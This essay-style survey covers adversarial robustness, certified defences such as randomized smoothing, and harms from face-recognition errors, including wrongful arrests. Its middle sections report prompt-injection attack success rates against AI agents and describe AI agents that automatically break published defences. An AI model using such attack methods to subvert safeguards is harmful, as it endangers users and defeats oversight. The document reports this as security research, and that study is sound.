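The difference is about 17 points either way. The human figures are rough, because all three people belonged to the research team and the calculation assumes that they would have correctly labelled every picture the network got right. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, which are only 32 pixels wide. The comparison favours people because the attack targeted only the network, but the correction for invalid pictures could only raise the network's score, because the team looked for such pictures only among the network's mistakes.

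Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from zero to almost 74%, and the basic method has survived years of attempts to break it. But that accuracy was measured on a task with ten classes and tiny pictures, against an attacker who may change each pixel value by only 3% of its range. After a decade of work, the best network still mislabels about one in five of the attacked pictures that fit their labels. These results give little reason to expect the same approach to secure a system that has to handle any input.

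### Whether language models are harder to defend

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that, with language models, research on attacks and defences has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Defences are harder to test on language models than on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, so errors are easy to count. A language model's developer may want it never to produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, and that model also makes mistakes. There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker can change the input, because harmful text is unwelcome whatever the user typed. Gradient searches work less well on text because words can't be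 changed by tiny amounts. Companies also often update their models without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

Rando and colleagues consider several opposing views. One is that the problems seem harder because researchers have finally moved from toy cases to real security problems. They see value in demonstrating real dangers, but doubt that a field that can't solve its well-defined problems will solve the vague ones. Another is that language models have an easier task, because they only have to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must output "cat" for cats and for nothing else. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous information can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never output and harder to check that it never does.

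Many companies put several layers of safeguards around the model and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they are concerned that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly, and such secrecy has led to security failures in the past.

Rando and colleagues see hardly any improvement in how well newer models resist the worst attacks. The most common objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack, and they accept that this may be true of typical attacks.

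Recent tests of AI agents, language models that can take actions such as sending email, give some support to both sides. These tests examine prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks designed by hand for the situation succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks now lag behind defences.

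*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that adapts to each defence. It found that fixed tests often overstate how well a defence works, and that many defences either leave the agent insecure or make it much less useful. It also cites work in which attackers with the model's weights, plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

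These results are compatible because they apply to attackers with very different resources. The low rates in *AgentDyn* are reassuring for a company whose attackers make one attempt with a standard trick, but less so for an agent that reads hostile messages all day. If each message had an independent 3% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one in a hundred messages succeeded.

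### Whether AI agents can break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed an attack tuned to it. They were thinking of fixed procedures, but an AI agent can read a defence's code, write an attack, see how it fails and revise it, much as the researchers did.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents break image defences. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in the original research code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the published summary, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

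An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, describes a test with 24 exercises and 51 research implementations. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy, a lower bar than the complete defeats of 2018. The best agent at that time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research implementations, or about 21%. It got 31 of them running in a usable form and obtained a gradient from 22. It therefore failed more often because of hidden gradients and awkward code than at the final attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library.

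Part of the gap between exercises and research code is thus due to the age and untidiness of the software. The agents' training data may also have included published attacks on some of these defences, which could have helped them. This probably didn't matter much in the early tests, since giving an agent the published attack didn't significantly improve its results.

The team identified 211 papers that described a sufficiently distinct defence and came with code, but could get the code to work for only 46 of them after a few hours' effort on each. Independent researchers would struggle to check the robustness claimed in the rest, with or without an agent.

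Companies have released much stronger models since these tests, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that research agents given access to the weights of language models have since devised attacks that outperform more than 30 existing methods. Such agents could help defenders as well as attackers. The early ones cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so developers could afford to run one before publishing a claim. A successful attack would disprove the claim, but developers would learn much less from a failed one, because the agent tries only some of the possible attacks and a defence has to withstand all of them.

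## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated budget alters the model's answer. A model has certified robustness where such proofs exist, and its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a proof. A sound certificate covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has tried, so the cycle of defences and re-evaluations would end for those changes.

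### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared pairs of networks with the same design. One network in each pair received only adversarial training, while the other was also trained to make its answers easy to prove. The researchers attacked both with AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, and ran a verifier, a program that searches for proofs. The tests included TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

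| Pictures and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Survived AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attacks only | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | For proofs | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attacks only | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For proofs | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Attacks only | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
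| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | For proofs | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

A network's true robustness lies between the lower limit set by proofs and the upper limit set by attacks. That range is 0 to 72.41% for the network in the first row and 65.08% to 68.39% for the one in the second. The attack-trained networks have zeros because the verifier couldn't settle any of the ten pictures it tried for each network, despite spending up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The zeros don't show that these networks fail everywhere.

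A verifier that always reaches an answer can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Faster verifiers calculate approximate limits on the network's output, so they sometimes can't prove that a safe picture is safe.

### Following bounds through the layers

The two-pixel network shows how such limits work. Its picture has a left pixel of 0.8 and a right pixel of 0.3. If an attacker may change each by up to 0.1, the left pixel stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and the right between 0.2 and 0.4. The first unit's total, 2x₁ − 2x₂, is therefore between 0.6 and 1.4, and its output is between 0.65 and 0.80. The second unit's output is between 0.20 and 0.35. The last unit receives at least 3 × 0.65 − 3 × 0.35, or about 0.9, so the score is at least 0.71. Because this is above one half, it proves that no allowed change can alter the answer, without testing the changes individually.

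This method is called interval bound propagation. Here its lower limit equals the worst score an attacker can reach, but in larger networks it is usually below that score. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and so allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers this slack builds up until the limits are too loose to be useful.

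Developers therefore train networks to keep the slack small. Melis and colleagues minimise

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

The attack loss is small when the network responds to an attacked image as an adversarially trained network responds to the original. The interval loss is the worst loss that the propagated bounds allow. Lowering α improves clean accuracy. It also improves certified accuracy at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy quickly disappears.

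At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network trained for proofs is almost 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than its counterpart trained against attacks. SortNet, a specialised design, does better at this budget, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%, but it still misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. The RobustBench leader, a much larger network without proofs, misclassifies about 6%.

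Even these modest figures may be too optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test pictures they use to report results. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate pictures instead, performance was always worse. The team also tuned older methods more carefully and found they remained competitive at 8/255, where progress has stalled. Checking the best CIFAR-10 networks from a single method at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, but a shorter time limit per picture cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best.

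Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. If the top score leads the runner-up by 2, and that lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance the input moves, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews these methods, which are named after the mathematical term for such a limit. They need only one pass through the network, but they restrict its design and have done poorly on large photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with a billion weights.

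### Voting over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use randomised smoothing to build a new classifier around any existing one, without analysing the network. To classify a picture, the new classifier makes many copies and adds fresh random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the new classifier returns the most common label.

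A small change to the picture barely changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote much. If the winning label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5, "cat" wins 90% of the votes and "dog" gets the other 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

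In the proof for two labels, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture, and a tenth of the cloud lies in the region labelled "dog". When the attacker moves the picture, the cloud moves with it. She can change the answer with the smallest move if the "dog" region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to her path. A tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations to one side of its centre, so with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away. Once the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, half the copies are beyond it and the vote is tied.

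Real networks seldom separate classes with a flat boundary, which is the worst case, so an attacker may have to move an image further than 0.64 to change the prediction. But the vote shares alone can't rule out such a boundary, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from them.

In practice nobody knows the exact vote shares. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to estimate how often it wins. They replace pA with a cautious lower estimate and set pB to 1 minus that estimate. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the radius is 0.63. If they used only 100 copies for the estimate and 90 were labelled "cat", it would be less than 0.4. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so its certificates are very likely to be correct but not certain, unlike those from the interval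 method.

### What a radius of 0.64 allows

The radius is a straight-line distance, measured with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, a radius of 0.64 would let an attacker change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or a hundred values by 16 steps each. Spreading the change evenly over the whole photograph would move each value by only 0.4 of a step, which an ordinary image file can't record.

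The usual budget of 8/255 per value permits much larger changes, up to a length of 12.2 on such a photograph, and the certificate doesn't cover most of them. It also doesn't cover turning one black pixel white or shifting a typical picture sideways by one pixel, because both changes exceed the certified length. The network may well give the same answer after any of these changes, but nobody has proved that it will.

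The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ at 0.5, the noise added to one copy of the photograph has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius. The original classifier has to recognise objects through this noise, so smoothing reduces clean accuracy. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the objects harder to recognise.

### From 49% to 74% on ImageNet

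In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that worked at full resolution on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best certified results since then come from adding a denoiser, a network that cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. The certificate still holds because the formula applies to any classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined. Denoisers introduce errors of their own, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on particularly damaging examples of those errors.

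| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues: certified (clean) | Hedayatnia and colleagues: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the newer method's lead over earlier denoisers is less certain. It scored 74% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% for the best earlier result, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested it on only 100 ImageNet photographs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way.

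Smoothing still lowers clean accuracy. A larger classifier from the same family scores 88.6% without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), compared with 79% for the smoothed classifier here. Some of that gap must come from the difference in size.

### Paying for the proof

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics processor. Classifying a photograph without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were enough, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to prevent an answer by bringing the vote close to a tie.

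Hedayatnia and colleagues ran 10,000 copies of each photograph through a denoiser with 552 million weights. The copies don't depend on one another, so many processors can share the work, but *RRISE* (2026) still describes smoothing as hard to use when an answer is needed quickly.

Using fewer copies weakens the provable guarantee. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies to certify a network intrusion detector. On one dataset, the share of inputs that survived attack exceeded the certified share by up to 30 percentage points, partly because estimates from so few copies must be conservative.

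Other shortcuts change the guarantee itself. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the number of passes through the network from 2,000 to 51, but it limits only the average error rate and no longer gives a sound certificate for each input. That may suit a company filtering millions of messages, but it is much less useful to a patient who wants to know about her own scan. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a linear approximation of the network near each input, so its results depend on how good that approximation is.

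### Certificates for wrong answers

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people expect more from certificates than the mathematics delivers. A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer won't change within a certain distance of the input, but not that the answer is right. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for three in four noisy copies of any picture, whatever it shows. With σ at 0.5, every picture would get a certificate with a radius of 0.34, but the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%.

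Adversarial examples can have certificates too. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat until 90% of its noisy copies are classified as "dog", the system will return "dog" with a radius of 0.64, and the certificate will be correct. Researchers who report certified accuracy avoid this problem because they know the true labels and exclude wrong answers, but a company receiving pictures from strangers doesn't have those labels.

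The certificate is still of some use to that company. If the attacker must have changed the picture by less than 0.64, the classifier would give the original the same answer, so her change did not cause any error. But this conclusion depends on the attacker's limit, which is an assumption in the defender's proof. An attacker doesn't have to obey it, and the company can't check whether she did by looking at the picture.

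An attacker can also make changes that the certificate's measure of distance covers poorly. A certificate based on straight-line distance gives weaker protection against many tiny changes, and little or none against rotation. Cullen and colleagues argue that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, and that companies should therefore show them only to people they trust. They also worry that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" and that a company with a "guarantee" will neglect other precautions.

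They consider the reply that any improvement, even an incomplete one, makes a model safer. They accept this, but expect the word "guarantee" to create a false sense of safety that outweighs the benefit. Whether it does depends on how companies and customers behave, which their paper does not measure. Their mathematical point is stronger because it holds however carefully a company words its claims.

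### Tasks that someone can write down

Certificates are most useful where engineers can say in advance which changes matter and what the right answer is. Kaulen and colleagues mention systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres. Suppose such a network receives the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and the distance sensor is accurate to within 20 metres. A certificate for distance changes of up to 20 metres then covers every reading that a working sensor could give. The 20-metre limit comes from the sensor's specification and doesn't depend on an attacker keeping changes small.

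Engineers can use a verifier to try to prove that a collision-avoidance network follows a rule, for example that it never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is less than 500 metres ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers every combination of readings that fits the description, including those no test flight has produced. Nobody can write a comparable rule for photographs of stop signs, because no formula specifies which pictures a person would recognise as showing one.

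Some digital tasks also have natural units of change. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths a sequence classifier by deleting random parts of the input, and certifies its answer against a stated number of edits. Counting edits suits text better than measuring the distance between colour values, though a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The proof for the aircraft would still hold if the engineers had typed 50 metres when they meant 500. It would not cover a broken sensor or a programming error outside the network, and it couldn't establish whether the aircraft should be flying there.

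A rule can be proven robust and still be bad. The biased rule that Slack and colleagues built uses only a defendant's race, so its answer stays the same whatever a clerk enters for age or earlier arrests. Anyone could prove it completely robust to mistakes in those entries, but the proof would not help a defendant who objected to the use of his race.

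## Who bears the cost when systems fail

By design, a rule like that one hurts the people it singles out. McQuillan claims that accidental failures caused by AI's brittleness also overwhelmingly harm people who are already marginalised. This could happen because models make more mistakes about those people, because institutions use models on them more often, or because each mistake does them more harm. We can check this for face recognition, because researchers have measured its errors by group for years and court files record what police did with some of them.

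### Error rates by skin type and sex

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. Two widely used test collections were mostly light-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined which of six skin types each person had, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker halves. The table shows the share of each group that the services misclassified in spring 2017.

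| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate in the last column depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government collection, only 4.4% of the people were darker women and 59.4% were lighter men. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate with that mix would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

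The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, who had a full range of skin types and portraits with consistent pose and lighting. Among them, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. IBM and Face++ said they used deep learning, while Microsoft mentioned only "advanced statistical algorithms".

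All three companies released new versions within seven months. A second audit in August 2018 used the same portraits, which the companies had not seen. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse than Microsoft and Face++, misclassifying 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too, but the results suggest that publicity made companies fix a problem they could have fixed earlier.

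### How wide the gaps are now

Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can miss a true match or declare a false one. In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. It found that error rates differed between demographic groups in many but not all of the algorithms, and that the gaps were much larger for false matches than for missed ones. A missed match may mean that someone has to try again to unlock her phone, but a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

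Accuracy has since improved. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the share of missed matches in NIST's test of good frontal portraits fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. By March 2026, the best system for comparing mug shots missed one true match in 500 when set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

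The gaps have not closed at the same pace. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results from March 2025, sets each algorithm to make three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. It then measures each group's rate by comparing different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top system made false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly one in 50 and one in 15,000.

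That ratio compares two small groups, so it is noisy. The averages for the ten best systems are more reliable. On average, those systems made about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Even these averages may overstate the effect of race, because cameras and labelling errors also differ between countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5.

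A large ratio between two tiny error rates may not matter for unlocking a phone, but it can matter in a police search, because many systems compare the picture with every face on file. Suppose a file holds 10,000 people of the same sex, age group and region as the person in the picture, but not that person. At one false match per million comparisons, the search has a 1% chance of naming the wrong person, and at 23 times that rate, the chance is about 21%. Not every search system works this way, and in 2019 a few of the most accurate ones had no detectable gap in false matches.

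Some developers have greatly reduced their gaps in successive versions, while others have let them grow. The training data is part of the cause. A network that had seen only one Black person in training would probably learn to identify him by his skin color, and would then confuse him with other Black people. But balancing the numbers isn't enough. One collection had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture.

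All these measurements use fairly good photographs. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance pictures with known identities, so it is uncertain how large the gap is in the pictures police often use. The Federation cites some evidence that it grows as pictures get harder to match. Police may not be using the best software either. A NIST presentation from 2026 lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says Britain's police inspectorate found that forces were still using an algorithm they knew was more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities.

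### From a blurred picture to seventeen months in jail

In December 2020, attackers left a security guard at a railway station near St. Louis, Missouri, with a brain injury. He repeatedly told police that he couldn't remember the men. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* draws on court records and Christopher Gatlin's lawsuit to describe how the investigation led to him.

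| Step | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | An investigator submitted a blurry surveillance image, taken from above, of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The system's manual said that pictures had to be of high quality | Institutional choice |
| Search | The software searched more than 250,000 mug shots and returned several candidates, including Gatlin. Nothing else connected him with the attack | Model error |
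| Line-up | Police showed the guard six photographs. He leaned towards another man, then wavered, and chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing | Institutional choice |
| Arrest | Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and the guard's choice became the evidence for the charges | Institutional choice |
| Detention | Gatlin couldn't pay a cash bond of $75,000 and spent about 17 months in jail | Institutional choice |

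Even the second step is only partly the software's fault. If the attacker's mug shot wasn't on file, every candidate would have been wrong, and a better network might have picked a different innocent man or, at best, nobody. Gatlin claims in his lawsuit that Amazon's software is defective. Amazon replies that its terms forbid police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it doesn't know how the St. Louis police used it.

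A judge threw out the guard's identification in February 2024, after Gatlin's lawyer obtained an officer's camera footage of the line-up. The charges were dropped the next month. Any of the human decisions in the table could have been different, even with the same software.

### One match, two decisions

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false identity cards to steal from banks when face recognition software matched a photograph from one of the cards to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a Fargo detective obtained a warrant without checking the match against other evidence. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home and her car. According to her lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee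 grandmother in jail for months?*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In March 2026, Fargo officials admitted errors in the investigation.

The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket manager, whom it calls Nick, after face recognition software correctly identified him in photographs. A man trying to meet a 13-year-old girl online had taken the photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. Deputies arrested Nick without finding out who had sent them, so even a perfectly accurate network would have led to the same arrest. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees.

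US courts have begun to examine how police act on face recognition matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue the detective who had arrested him, ruling that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated match.

### How many people, and which people

The most reliable recent figure comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the victims. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) counts 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police use of technology, put the number at 16 or more. Nick's arrest doesn't meet the ACLU's definition because the match was correct.

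The true number could be much higher. In Reno, Nevada, a detective concluded that a fellow officer had wrongly arrested a casino visitor after a face recognition alert. Her superiors ordered her not to write a report, according to court records cited in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. It is also impossible to calculate an error rate from the 15 cases without knowing how many arrests began with a face recognition match. New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology.

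Most of the known victims are not white, and many are Black. The accuracy gaps that NIST measured could produce this pattern, but so could police practice, even if the software were equally accurate for every group. Suppose two groups are the same size, but police search for people from one of them twice as often and hold twice as many of their mug shots. That group is then subject to twice as many searches, each with twice as many chances of a false match, so it suffers four times as many false matches. If the software is also twice as likely to confuse members of that group, they suffer eight times as many, and fixing the software would only bring that back to four times.

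There is evidence for the first two factors. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be the subject of a face recognition search. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people weren't white. Staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

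### Harm from simpler systems

McQuillan uses deep learning as the technical reference point for most of his book, but he says that some of its cases are "precursor algorithmic systems", which help to automate decisions without any machine learning. The examples in his essay on human disposability are just as mixed. He calls the no-fly list the prototypical example. US officials could place people on it without "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts". PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, grew out of anthropologists' models of how people forage. ShotSpotter uses microphones and software, including some AI, to pick out gunshots, but a human analyst decides whether to send police.

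Another of McQuillan's examples, NarxCare, uses machine learning to score US patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Vets write prescriptions for dogs in the owner's name, and the system has counted those drugs as the owner's. Hospitals and doctors have then refused painkillers to people with serious conditions. McQuillan doesn't say whether NarxCare contains a deep network, but it hardly matters here. The fault was in the prescription records, so a short list of readable rules would have produced the same error.

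Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm on a far larger scale using only division. From 2015 to 2019, the government checked welfare payments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so benefits rightly received while out of work looked like overpayments. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people and left many to prove they owed nothing. The rule was easy to understand and worked as designed, so the harm did not come from the opacity or fragility of deep networks. The harm fell on people with little money because the scheme checked only people who had claimed benefits.

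These cases support McQuillan's claim about who gets hurt, but they are much weaker evidence that deep learning is the cause, since a no-fly list or simple division could do the same kind of harm.

### Costs that fall on other people

When people choose a system for themselves, they usually bear the cost of its failures. The man who died when his Tesla failed to recognise a white truck had been using a feature of his own car. Pictures altered to fool a chatbot could mislead any shopper, rich or poor, who asks it for advice. About 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, mostly to unlock phones or banking apps, and when it fails they type a code. So "overwhelmingly" is too strong for the failures of deep networks in general. It fits better where an institution uses a system on people who never agreed to it and can't easily leave.

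Even there, not all the victims are from minorities; Lipps, for example, is white. Nick had a steady job and a house in the suburbs. He faced charges that carried up to five years in prison, but his wife could afford to bail him out after one night. Gatlin stayed in jail for 17 months because he couldn't afford bail, and Lipps was locked up for so long that she could no longer pay her bills. A search can misidentify people at any income, but someone with savings can get out of jail sooner and hire a lawyer to find the mistake. The known cases may understate this difference, because people without lawyers are less likely to sue or to interest a journalist.

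### Whether people would do worse

Defenders of face recognition can reply that police arrested innocent people long before they had software. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to many of the US convictions that DNA tests later overturned, and Gatlin's case would probably have collapsed sooner if the guard had not picked him. People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces of a race they have seen less often, so relying on people instead would not remove the racial gap. The Federation of American Scientists says that face recognition is often more accurate than people, and that its errors tend to occur on difficult pictures, where people may be unable to correct them.

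But software also makes far more comparisons than a person could. If a detective compares a picture with 100 local suspects and makes one false match in 1,000 comparisons, she will make a false match in about one search in ten. Software that makes one false match in a million comparisons is a thousand times more accurate, but if it checks 250,000 faces per search, it will average one false match every four searches. The detective's suspects also live nearby or have some known connection with the case, whereas Lipps lived some 1,200 miles from the banks and, according to her lawsuit, had never been to North Dakota.

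The false alert rate for live facial recognition cameras looks very different when measured per scan than when measured per alert. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. That is fewer than one error per 100,000 scans, but about one in 26 alerts pointed to the wrong person. At the casino in the Reno case, the security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure closer to 50%.

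A fair comparison would count wrongful arrests in similar investigations with and without the software. British police could in principle supply the numbers, since each year they request more than 300,000 searches of pictures from cameras, phones and social media. But inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. There is good evidence that software is often better than people at comparing two faces, but that evidence doesn't show whether police who use the software arrest fewer innocent people.

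## The argument that technical fixes leave social problems in place

More accurate face recognition may do little to prevent wrongful arrests if police still arrest people on a match alone. Some critics of AI make a similar argument about technical fixes in general. A technical fix is a change to a model, its data or its software, offered as the remedy for a harm connected with its use. Adversarial training, certificates, explanation methods and better-balanced face datasets can all be technical fixes in this sense.

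The argument runs as follows:

1. The organisation that deploys a system chooses its objective and the test that a fix has to pass.
2. In contested uses, much of the harm comes from that objective and from what the organisation does with the output.
3. A fix brings the system closer to its objective, but changes neither the objective nor the organisation.
4. A fix can therefore succeed by its own measure and leave much of the harm in place.

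Some critics go further and claim that successful fixes make these social problems worse, because a system that seems to work looks legitimate, so organisations use it more.

A formula shows how far apart these two conclusions are. Suppose an organisation uses a system N times and a share e of the outputs are wrong. If a wrong output does harm a on average and a correct one does harm b, the total harm is

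H = N(e·a + (1 − e)·b).

A fix lowers the error rate, e, but not b, the harm done by each correct output, so even a perfect fix removes all the harm only if b is zero. Suppose a system is used 1,000 times with an error rate of 10%, and each wrong output does 10 units of harm and each correct one does 2. The total harm is 2,800, and a perfect fix lowers it only to 2,000. If the organisation then doubles its use of the system, the total rises to 4,000, more than before the fix. Nobody can measure harm this precisely, and b is the hardest part to agree on, because people who disagree about a policy also disagree about whether enforcing it correctly is a harm.

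### What a fairness guarantee leaves out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful version of the argument. The paper is about attempts to make machine learning fair, but much of it also applies to robustness and explanation. Computer scientists describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. The paper argues that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts, so it is a mistake for a designer to look for it in the software alone. It describes five "traps" that follow from this mistake, and its main example is the risk score that a judge sees when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

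The framing trap is the failure to model everything that determines the outcome. Suppose scoring software recommends release for 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but overrides a fifth of the release recommendations for the second, so the court releases 70 people from the first group and 56 from the second. The court treats the groups unequally even though the software's guarantee of equal treatment is correct.

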